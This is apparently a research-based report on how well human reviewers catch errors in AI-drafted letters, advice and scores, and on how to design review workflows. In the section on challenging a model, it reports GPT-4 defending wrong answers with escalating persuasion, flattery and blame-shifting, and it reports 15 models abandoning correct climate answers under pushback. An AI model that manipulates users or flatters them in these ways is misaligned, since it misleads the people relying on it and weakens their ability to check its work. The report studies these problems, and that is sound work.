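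The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias. That is probably part of it, but the trial had no group working without AI, so the size of the bias is hard to judge. A physician who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice could still score lower than the other group, because she would have lost the help they got on those cases. How much lower depends on how useful the sound advice was. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, mentions an earlier randomised experiment in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. If the same held in Pakistan, most of the gap would come from physicians being misled. But the cases and physicians were different, so this is only weak evidence.

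The trial also can't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant received it. Physicians with that much training remained vulnerable, even when they were free not to use the advice.

### Physicians answering patients

The insurer's problem is more like reviewing a draft than making a diagnosis. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area to review 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and to edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one dealt with all four.

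Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Software could plausibly have caught the first two by looking up the medicine and the current guidance. The blood clot and the sick child are a bigger problem for the expert-review view, because they call for the judgement that experts are supposed to contribute. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the problem with the reply about the child.

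At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So at least a fifth edited the draft, perhaps softening a phrase or cutting a sentence, but left the error in. An insurer that counts edits as proof of review would record these drafts as checked.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. This is worrying because it suggests that reviewers may not notice when they are reviewing badly.

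The simulation was small and included only four errors, so the results depend heavily on which errors the researchers chose. It also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies, some of whom might have missed the ketoacidosis too. The finding that a qualified reader misses most of the errors is therefore solid for these drafts but only a rough estimate for others.

### Experts who rated the work first

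*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested experts in a different order. Its software uses a language model to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and gave their own scores before seeing the software's. They then saw its scores and reasons, rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own scores.

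The researchers had replaced some of the assistant's scores with ones that were wrong by at least two points. They warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores, but did not mention the planted errors. After the researchers discarded doubtful items, 26 planted errors remained.

Experts gave a planted error an agreement rating of 1 or 2 in 44% of cases, and they did the same to 10% of the sound scores. The larger the error, the more often they caught it:

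| Size of planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

The experts missed even four-point errors, the largest the scale allows, almost half the time. They caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

The experts seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them where the software's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. An expert who had already given her own score had no reason to change it if she disagreed with the software, so the low revision rate doesn't mean the experts accepted the planted errors. It is more telling that they rarely moved toward those errors. Of the 312 scores they gave where the software's was a planted error, they changed about 66, and only about 11 of those changes, under 4% of the 312 scores, were in the direction of the error.

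The blind round seems to have protected the experts' own judgement quite well, but they still let more than half of the errors pass without clear disagreement. An insurer would need its experts both to judge correctly and to object to errors. If the claims handler has the right excess in her notes but doesn't object to the incorrect £250 in the draft, the policyholder still gets a wrong letter.

If the insurer's reviewers performed at the same rates, they would catch 88 of the 200 faulty letters and question 980 of the 9,800 sound ones. Their actual results could differ, because the quality of a lesson is much more a matter of opinion than the size of an excess. A single researcher set the correct scores after seeing the software's comments, and the experts often disagreed with one another when scoring blind. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out errors that required knowledge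 from outside the video.

The study has one example of what happens when an expert lacks that knowledge. A biology video wrongly said that DNA is copied during prophase I, a stage of cell division, when it is copied earlier. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge. They were qualified to assess teaching but not necessarily biology, and a reviewer needs to be qualified to judge the specific claim being checked.

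### Why experts miss errors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in clinicians advised by software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review says the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

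| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but still got most of the mammograms wrong. An insurer that tested its reviewers only on letters without errors would miss such a difference between them.

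The mammogram study used only a category, with no text. Language models add fluent prose, which removes a cue that readers rely on. Clumsy sentences and spelling mistakes in a person's letter often suggest that the writer was also careless with the facts, but a model writes false sentences as smoothly as true ones. *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, an essay that has not been peer reviewed, links this to Reber and Schwarz's (1999) finding that people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easier to process. *Augmentation or erosion?* also suggests that fluent, confident text may strengthen automation bias, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

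Anchoring is a related problem. People who start from a figure or an explanation tend to adjust it too little, even when they have good reason to abandon it. The physician who reads that a child has a stomach bug may never consider other causes, because a stomach bug explains some of the symptoms. Medical Economics lists this kind of fixation among the possible reasons for the missed errors, along with workload and burnout. The experts in EduPanel had their own scores as an anchor, which may be why the planted scores had little effect on them.

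Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for a knife in X-ray images of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. Someone who has seen hundreds of bags without a knife stops searching each bag sooner and needs stronger evidence before raising the alarm. Reading a letter is a different task, but the same thing could happen to a reviewer whose last 40 letters were fine. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were sound, but they didn't test this by varying the share of faulty drafts.

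If rarity does have this effect on readers, the experiments overstate how well the insurer's reviewers would do. Half the advice was faulty in the trial in Pakistan, as was the advice for 12 of the 40 later mammograms (30%). Four of the 18 replies to patients were faulty (22%). Only 2% of the insurer's letters are faulty, so a reviewer who reads 50 letters a day would see about one error a day.

A better model could then make reviewers worse at catching errors. One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* describes an experiment in which recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. The researcher called this "falling asleep at the wheel". To use invented figures, suppose the insurer's new model halves the number of faulty letters from 400 to 200 a month, and the reviewers, who now see fewer errors, catch 30% of them instead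 of 60%. The number of errors that reach customers falls only from 160 to 140. But the number that reviewers report falls from 240 to 60, so the insurer might easily think it had done much better than that.

### Asking the model to defend its answer

A reviewer who has doubts may well raise them with the model, since it is already on the screen. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh reports what happened when employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, raised their doubts with GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified how GPT-4 responded to questions and challenges.

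GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation, and did so more intensely as the consultants pushed harder. At first it added more statistics and analysis to support the same conclusion. When a consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. One reply included an apology for the confusion but shifted the blame by stating that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data.

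MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, warns that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgement. For example, a consultant who questions one growth rate may get back four more figures that also need checking.

Walsh puts the study's size at 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244. Probably 244 people did the task and 72 of them questioned the answers. Walsh describes the 72 as the consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Another article by Walsh, *3 ways to use AI*, covers a sister study by largely the same researchers, in which 244 BCG employees did the same kind of task on a platform built on GPT-4. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a page from the training company Skills4Good AI, mentions 132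 validation attempts, which would be just under two for each of the 72. Claims about how GPT-4 responded to a challenge therefore rest on 72 people.

Walsh's article describes GPT-4's persuasion tactics in detail, but it doesn't report how many consultants dropped a right answer because of them. One Useful Thing, whose writer helped run the BCG experiment, reports that consultants with AI gave less accurate answers than consultants without it. That comparison includes people who never questioned GPT-4, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the persuasion.

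Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, objects that the BCG study used a model from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. His doubt seems mistaken, or at least the researchers disagreed, since they scored the consultants' memos partly on whether the recommendation was correct. His objection to the model's age is fair, and there seems to be no published repeat of the study on a newer model.

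Related studies suggest that models vary a lot in how well they correct their own errors. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports on a University of Arizona test of seven models, in which GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their previous errors when given a chance to reconsider, while GPT-3.5 corrected only 32%. All of these models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

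Researchers at University College London, working for UNESCO, the United Nations' education and science agency, found the opposite fault. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, they challenged 15 models that had given correct answers about climate science, and every model eventually agreed with a false claim. Eight in ten switches to a wrong answer came at the first mild disagreement. The wording of the challenges may partly explain the difference. The BCG consultants often asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its answer, which invites a defence, whereas the users in the climate study told the model it was wrong.

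A reviewer can't verify a figure from a policy by questioning the model. Suppose the correct figure is £500. If the model wrote £250 and she asks whether it is sure, it may produce three paragraphs on why £250 is right. If it wrote £500 and she says she thought it was £250, it may apologise and change its answer.

The BCG researchers, as quoted by Skills4Good AI, recommend moving validation "outside the conversational loop." For the claims handler, that means closing the chat and opening the schedule. The researchers also suggest teaching staff to recognise persuasive tactics, asking the model for neutral answers instead of confident narrative ones, and running judge models alongside the system to criticise its output. Unlike the schedule, a judge model may share the first model's mistakes, as described earlier.

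### Poor reviewing or the limit of expertise

People who favour expert review can reply that these experiments tested it under bad conditions. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. The researchers showed the radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row to build their trust. The physicians who answered patients received a finished draft, and many of the BCG consultants sought reassurance from the model they were supposed to be checking. None of the experiments required anyone to check each consequential claim against a source. On this argument, the experiments are evidence against careless review, which supporters of expert review do not defend.

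The sister study at BCG offers some support. It divided the 244 consultants by how they worked:

| Name in the study | Share | Way of working |
|---|---|---|
| Centaurs | 14% | Did the core analysis themselves and used AI for specific help |
| Cyborgs | 60% | Worked with AI throughout, questioning and extending its output |
| Self-automators | 27% | Handed nearly the whole task to AI |

The centaurs made the most accurate recommendations. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, gives the example of a centaur who asked the AI for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. The cyborgs validated the AI's output within the conversation, but they were less accurate. Among the self-automators, 44% accepted the AI's output unchanged.

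This fits the advice to read the source and reach an answer before looking at a draft. However, the consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with and felt less need to hand over the analysis for that reason. Only an experiment that assigned people to a way of working could separate its effect from that of skill.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the conditions of review matter. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that deliberately adding friction to the review of AI-written text can make people more accurate without taking them significantly longer. Researchers in a 2026 trial tested warning lights, another way to make a reader pause. If modest changes like these improve the results, the reviewers in the other experiments could have done better.

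If every missed error counts as proof that the review wasn't proper, though, no experiment could count against the view. To make it testable, its supporters have to define proper review in advance and state how much it should catch. In a fair test, reviewers would get the source before the draft, be required to check each consequential claim against it, and have enough time to do so. The draft would contain planted errors at about the 2% rate of ordinary work. The studies described here include no such test.

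EduPanel comes closest, because its experts watched and judged each video before they saw the software's scores. They were rarely misled, which supports reading the source first. But they also failed to object clearly to 56% of the planted errors, and anchoring or skipping the source can't easily explain that. They may have been reluctant to call a score wrong when it was a matter of taste. A claims handler with £500 in her notes should find it much easier to object to £250, though it would still be optimistic to assume that she catches nearly everything.

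She also has little control over the conditions her defenders consider so important. Her managers decide how many letters she gets in a day, whether the screen shows the file or the draft first, and what happens to her if she refuses to sign.

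## The view that people and software should be designed as one system

Advocates of socio-technical design want the claims handler's managers to plan her working conditions and the software together. The idea comes from coal mining and predates ChatGPT by about seventy years.

### Coal faces, control rooms and layers of defence

In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London published a study of how mechanisation had affected British miners. *Sociotechnical Systems*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's page on the study, explains that miners had previously dug short faces of coal in small, close teams that did every task themselves. The new "longwall" method spread the men over long distances and divided the work between shifts. According to *Socio-technical approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, the study gave rise to the idea of treating a production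 unit as a socio-technical system, in which the machinery and the organisation of the work affect each other.

Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two longwall faces in *Alternative Work Organizations*. Both were in the same seam and had the same cutting technology and tasks. On one, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid for a single task. On the other, 41 men worked as one team, shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts.

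The separate groups made work for one another. The cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the next group to dig out. Other men left old roof supports lying in the track of the cutting machine. About a third of all time at the face went on work outside the main tasks, most of which one group had caused for another. Nobody objected much, because the mine paid for it. On the shared face, such work took up less than 1% of the time.

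| | 14 separate groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks worked without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

A comparison of only two coal faces provides limited evidence. They were in different pits, and the one with separate groups had a less efficient haulage system, which the output figures aren't adjusted for. Pay, rotation and team structure also differed, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. But the men cut the coal with the same technology on both faces, so the technology can't explain the difference in output.

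An insurer can recreate the 14 groups without meaning to. If it judges the team that runs the model by the number of drafts, and the reviewers by the number of letters they clear, nobody is responsible for removing last year's policy schedule from the claim file. The schedule can stay there indefinitely, so a reviewer corrects the excess in one letter and a colleague corrects it in another the next week.

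In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at people who supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and designers often give little thought to supporting those tasks.

One of those tasks is watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on something uneventful for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can detect the faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

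Bainbridge also described what she called an impossible task, in which a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether its decisions are right. This applies only partly to letters. The model drafts faster than the claims handler, but the handler may well know better which excess applies. The handler can also take an hour to think about a letter, which isn't possible with a failing reactor, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her argument counts most against giving a reviewer a fast-moving queue of drafts that are nearly all fine.

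The idea of layered defences comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents and set out his model in the 1990s. An organisation has several defences between a hazard and the harm it could do. Each has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and harm follows when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work, and others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or a bad procedure, which managers and designers created long before the accident.

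The old schedule is a latent condition. It creates the same weakness in the grounding, in any automated check against the file, and in the work of a reviewer who looks no further than the file. Adding a reviewer to a finished tool therefore may not add much protection. She gets the errors that the software couldn't catch, at a pace she doesn't set, with the same faulty file to check them against, and she can't change the tool that keeps producing them. For these reasons, advocates of socio-technical design don't regard adding her as a design.

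### One letter from start to finish

Suppose a patient goes home after a week in hospital with a chest infection. Her kidneys got worse during the stay, so the doctors stopped ramipril, a blood pressure tablet, and want her family doctor (GP) to repeat a blood test in a week. A model drafts the letter to the GP. The draft includes an instruction to continue ramipril, because her record still contains the medicine list from the day she arrived, and it omits the blood test.

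*Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, by Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues, recommends a sequence of controls for EY, an accounting and consulting group: grading by risk, grounding, claim checks, abstention, human review and logging. The paper is a plan without results, so it can't show that the sequence works. The hospital in this example follows most of the sequence and gives more thought to the reviewer's job.

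The hospital starts by grading each part of the letter by the harm an error could do and how easily someone could find it.

| Part of the letter | Harm if wrong | How to check it | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the stay | Low | Look them up | Software copies them from the record |
| Medicines | High | Compare with current prescriptions | Software copies the list and a doctor confirms each change |
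| Tests the GP must arrange | High | Read the notes and know the plan | A doctor states them before seeing the draft |
| Account of the illness | Varies | Read the notes | The model drafts it and a doctor checks it |

In EY's paper, Shoeibi and colleagues instead set limits by line of business, which they label hypothetical: fewer than one unsupported claim per 1,000 outputs in audit, up to five in tax and up to ten in consulting. The audit limit would be laborious to verify. To be 95% confident of meeting it, someone would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no unsupported claims.

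The next step is grounding, for which the EY researchers suggest giving documents validity dates so that the software ignores any that are out of date. If the admission list expires as soon as a doctor changes a prescription, it never reaches the model and so can't lead the model to continue the ramipril. If the record doesn't contain an answer, the software leaves a visible blank in the letter, which is much easier to notice than a plausible invented dose. This fits Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously.

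Automated checks then compare the medicines with current prescriptions and look for items that every discharge letter must contain, such as a reason for each medicine stopped. EY's checklist sends a draft to a person when the draft fails a check or the model's confidence is low. This rule misses errors that the software passes with high confidence, so the paper also requires human review of high-stakes outputs. In the hospital, any letter that reports a changed medicine goes to a doctor who treated the patient, even if it passes every check.

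The doctor sees each claim next to the passage it came from, with the passage's date. Showing only supporting passages could mislead her, because "continue ramipril" would appear next to the admission list, which appears to confirm it. So the screen also shows the latest entry for the same medicine, in this case the order to stop it.

Her rota includes time for letters, and nobody can shorten the queue by releasing a letter she has stopped. EY's example standards allow at most 24 hours to correct an audit output and 12 hours to review a flagged tax output, but they set no minimum time for reading either. Deadlines are reasonable when a GP is waiting, but on their own they only encourage reviewers to go faster.

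Finally, she records what was wrong, and someone with authority over the tool finds out where the error began and which checks missed it. In this case, they change the rule about old medicine lists, and the error stops appearing in later letters. Without this step, the hospital would have the same problem as the coal mine. Each doctor would correct the ramipril in her own letter and leave the cause for the next doctor.

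### What the screen should show

A good tool can still give poor results when people use it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on their own, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Doctors would probably do better, but a hospital can't predict how well its staff will do with a model from the model's score when tested alone.

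A general warning is the easiest thing to add to a screen, but such warnings have a poor record. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that discrediting AI as a source in advance lowered people's general trust in it but didn't reduce the influence of particular false statements. This is plausible because a doctor can agree that AI makes mistakes and still have no reason to doubt a particular statement, such as that a patient takes ramipril.

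As noted earlier, sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone can increase it, even though the two can look equally helpful on a screen. In a large experiment that tested them separately, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that people given explanations also thought the answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions. In the discharge letter, "continue ramipril to control blood pressure" gives a clear reason for advice that is wrong. A link to the current prescription lets the doctor find the error with one click.

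Warnings seem to work better when they are specific. When Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told people where an AI system tended to fail, those people became better at finding its errors in three kinds of task. A hospital could, for example, tell its doctors that the tool sometimes restarts medicines that were stopped during a stay. It can only write such a warning if it has been recording errors, which is one reason to plan the screen and the error log together.

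Staff satisfaction is a poor guide to which screen design works. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred searching with a language model even when their decisions were less accurate. Records of what people do are more informative. Liu and colleagues (2026) studied logs from 77 people whose AI assistant sometimes gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the assistant too much often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the initial reading of the task. A hospital could similarly record whether a doctor opened the prescription before approving the letter, but if it judges doctors by this record, some will open the prescription without reading it.

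Most of this evidence comes from searches, quizzes and simulated advice, and very little comes from tools that organisations run. None of the studies compared different kinds of content, so nobody knows whether readers are naturally more careful with a drug dose than with a date.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people before they can accept a machine's answer. The software may delay the answer, ask for the user's own judgement first or prompt the user to consider what could go wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on nutrition decisions where some of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and concluded that it can reduce overreliance (accepting wrong output).

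When overreliance falls, people may simply be rejecting more advice of every kind rather than judging it better. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting where the model was uncertain, and some got advice that only implied the answer, so they had to work it out. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment. But they generally didn't make people better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad, and in some conditions people became more confident after making poor decisions about whether to rely on the advice.

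The insurer's letters show why that matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that forcing raises the share of faulty letters that reviewers stop from 40% to 60%, but also raises the share of sound letters they stop from 5% to 15%. They would catch 40 more faulty letters a month but hold up 980 more sound ones.

Checking a computer's work can also mean doing the work twice. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operator made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Similarly, if a doctor has to write her own version of every sentence before seeing the draft, she could just send her own version.

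In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried a milder form of forcing, in which people see the evidence first. Their software answers questions about food and health from a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, which other researchers extracted from over 155,000 scientific papers. The team first watched five graduate students use a plain chat window with the evidence in tables beside it. The team had planted errors and warned the students that answers might be wrong. The students still tended to read the answer first, then look through the tables for a match, and one accepted answers that "looked generic enough".

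The new version first shows a summary of the evidence, and the user has to tick a box confirming that she has reviewed the evidence and checked it for errors before she can see the answer. Of the six food scientists who tried it, one looked for answers in the evidence before ticking the box, another found the delay confusing because the summary seemed unrelated to the question, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The researchers also worry that people will learn to bypass trivial interruptions. Users could easily start ticking the box without reviewing the evidence, just as the operators Bainbridge described filled in a log without noticing the numbers.

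The same software supports progressive verification, in which users start with an overview and go into detail only where something seems wrong. They move from the summary to groups of related foods and chemicals, then to a single link, and finally to the sentence in the paper it came from. One participant noticed that the system had found surprisingly little about heart disease, discovered that it had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition, and got much more useful results after correcting the term. The same person doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound found in turmeric, and learned from the source that researchers had injected it into the blueberries as an experimental treatment.

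This saves effort because nobody has to read every source, but it relies on the user suspecting a problem first. Someone who knew less about blueberries might have stopped at the summary. A language model writes that summary, so it can leave out the detail that would have raised a doubt. If a fact is missing from both the evidence and the user's knowledge, nothing on the screen will reveal it. Lee and colleagues didn't measure time or workload, and they don't claim that the software improves verification. Showing that would take a controlled comparison with planted errors.

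For the discharge letter, the work could be divided between the two methods according to how much harm an error could do. Before the draft appears, the doctor answers two short questions about which medicines changed and what the GP needs to do. She checks the rest progressively. The software then compares her answers with the draft and flags any difference. This addresses the weakness in the EduPanel experiment, where experts who had already given their own scores still missed more than half of the planted errors. The doctor wouldn't have to notice that the blood test is missing from the draft, because she has already said there should be one. The idea is untested, and it fails if she forgets the blood test too.

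### Complexity, hidden checkers and relaxed layers

Critics can fairly call such a system complicated. Software selects documents, copies fields, tests claims, routes letters and displays evidence, and each step can fail in its own way. The food-science system has to rewrite the user's question, split it into smaller ones, match names to database entries and summarise the results. The heart-disease error began in the matching. Staff may also work around a system they dislike. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

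Advocates can reply that much of the complexity was there already. The hospital had an outdated medicine list in its records before it bought a model, and the final reviewer has to deal with that list whether or not a diagram shows it. Designing the whole system can also mean removing steps. Software that copies the medicines directly from current prescriptions replaces a drafting step, a check and some of the review. The hospital can also use the error log to find and drop checks that never catch anything the others miss. This reply is sensible, but it doesn't prove that the full workflow is better than a short checklist and an unhurried doctor. Neither EY's paper nor the food-science study makes that comparison.

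Layers can also make it unclear who is checking what. If the doctor assumes that the software has compared the medicines, and the software team assumes that she reads them, nobody notices when the comparison stops working. Bainbridge warned that operators have to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. EY's paper includes a template that names the people responsible for each group of controls, including data access, policies and guardrails, but it has no row for the reviewer's work.

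The obvious remedy is to show on the screen which checks the software has done and which are left to the doctor. The letter could include a note that the software compared the medicines with prescriptions at 2.10 p.m. and did not check the follow-up plan. The statement about what was not checked is the more useful part. Blanchard and colleagues point out that promoting a tool as already vetted invites people to treat its output as checked, and a row of green ticks could have the same effect on a busy doctor.

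That leads to the worry that the people responsible for each layer will relax because another exists. Bainbridge argued that operators won't monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Software teams could also tolerate more misses because a doctor reads the letter afterwards. If so, an extra layer adds less protection than its own detection rate suggests, and it could even leave the hospital worse off. The size of this effect with AI drafts is an open question, since the reviewer experiments described earlier didn't vary whether a software check came first.

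A hospital can limit this by giving the layers different work, so that the doctor isn't repeating a comparison she believes the software has already done. It can also measure each layer separately by planting errors in a few letters. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to deliberately raise a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted letters carry some of that risk. Telling doctors that test letters exist, and identifying each one as soon as they have dealt with it, should help them avoid blaming the tool for planted errors. The hospital also has to make sure that no test letter reaches a real GP.

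## What expertise reviewers need and how it is kept

If the hospital plants errors in discharge letters and its doctors catch few of them, managers have to work out what the doctors lack. Some people think a course on how language models fail should enable a professional to check their output. Others think only a specialist can review a specialist's letter, however much anyone else knows about AI. A third group would have specialists write tests and checklists that software or less specialised staff could apply to every letter.

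Physicians in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of general training, and faulty advice still misled them. This is evidence against relying on such training alone, but it doesn't show what they needed instead. "Expertise" can mean several abilities here, and a reviewer can easily have some without the others.

### Four kinds of competence

Suppose an administrator reviews the letter to the GP that lists ramipril as a medicine to continue and leaves out the blood test. She knows that the tool tends to list stopped medicines as ongoing, so she checks the current prescriptions, finds the order to stop ramipril and corrects that line. But she lacks the subject knowledge that a patient whose kidneys got worse needs a repeat blood test, so she can't notice that the request for one is missing.

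A kidney specialist knows about the blood test, but if she has never used the tool, she doesn't know where it makes mistakes. She may read the account of the illness closely, because that is where junior doctors make mistakes, and skim the list of medicines because it looks copied from the record.

Another doctor knows both the medicine and the tool but lacks skill in tracing claims to sources. She suspects the ramipril line, clicks on the source and finds ramipril on the outdated admission list. She then approves the letter without looking for a later entry.

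Finally, a junior doctor finds both errors but has no authority to stop the letter, and her consultant wants it sent by five o'clock. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence, comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that experts could feel pressured to agree with a machine. If they overrule it and a mistake follows, they have to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem safer. The junior doctor's managers have to give her the right to stop a letter and support her when she uses it, because more training won't help her.

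One reviewer doesn't need all four competences. A pharmacist could check the medicines and an administrator could check the dates, as long as whoever finds an error can get the letter stopped.

### What specialists look for

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) examines how scientists judge a model's answers about scholarly papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a model answered them from the text. The scientists and a developer of language software then labelled the errors separately. Of their 49 labels, 20 were common to both, 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. For example, the developer saw that an answer about testing a set of microphones lacked detail, while the scientist knew which test was missing and that most of the lessons for improving the equipment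 had come from it.

The team sorted the labels into a list of 20 error patterns and tested it with ten more scientists and engineers, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers and commented aloud on the answers. They then reviewed the answers again using a 34-question checklist based on the error patterns.

| Error in the answers | Experts who found it unprompted | Experts who found it with the checklist |
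|---|---|---|
| Misread the paper's content | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented details in citations | 1 | 8 |

(The paper's text names only five experts who found invented citations with the checklist.)

The experts were very good at judging meaning. One asked how a safety system helps during normal operation. The system only works in a crash, and the expert noticed that the model had missed this contradiction. Another asked how diffractive optics are made and got a description of what they do. "None of it's wrong," the expert said. "But it's not the question that was asked." Software that tests each claim against the paper could easily pass that answer.

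The ten reviewers checked numbers and equations carefully, but only one set out to check the citations. Another noticed a false citation only because it got the reviewer's own name wrong. They had written the papers themselves, so they knew the subject very well. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the reviewers didn't know models invent citations and were short of time.

The checklist seems to have filled that gap, but some of the improvement may come from reading the answers twice, because no group reread them without the checklist. The experts also found 34 questions tiring, which is a problem for daily use. It would probably be better to have software look up the citations, as the researchers suggest, and leave the experts to judge whether the answer makes the right point.

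The team used Mixtral, a fairly small and old model, partly because it runs on local computers. A leading model of 2026 would probably make fewer of these errors, but the experts would be no more likely to check a citation.

### Knowing where a tool goes wrong

A 2023 experiment at BCG shows that people can do worse with an AI tool when they don't know its weak spots. It involved 758 consultants, some with GPT-4 and some without. On tasks that suited GPT-4, those who used it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business case to make GPT-4 fail, in which the right answer depended on comparing a spreadsheet with interviews. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), a summary of the experiment, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the case right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two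 groups with GPT-4.

The consultants with GPT-4 presumably knew as much about business as their colleagues, most of whom solved the case without it. But they had no sign that GPT-4 would fail on this case, which seemed no harder than the others. Both GPT-4 groups did at least 13 points worse than the consultants without AI, even though one had received an overview of how to write good prompts.

This research is already out of date, even though it only appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026). A current model may well solve the case. But when a tool changes, a reviewer's knowledge of its weak spots also goes out of date.

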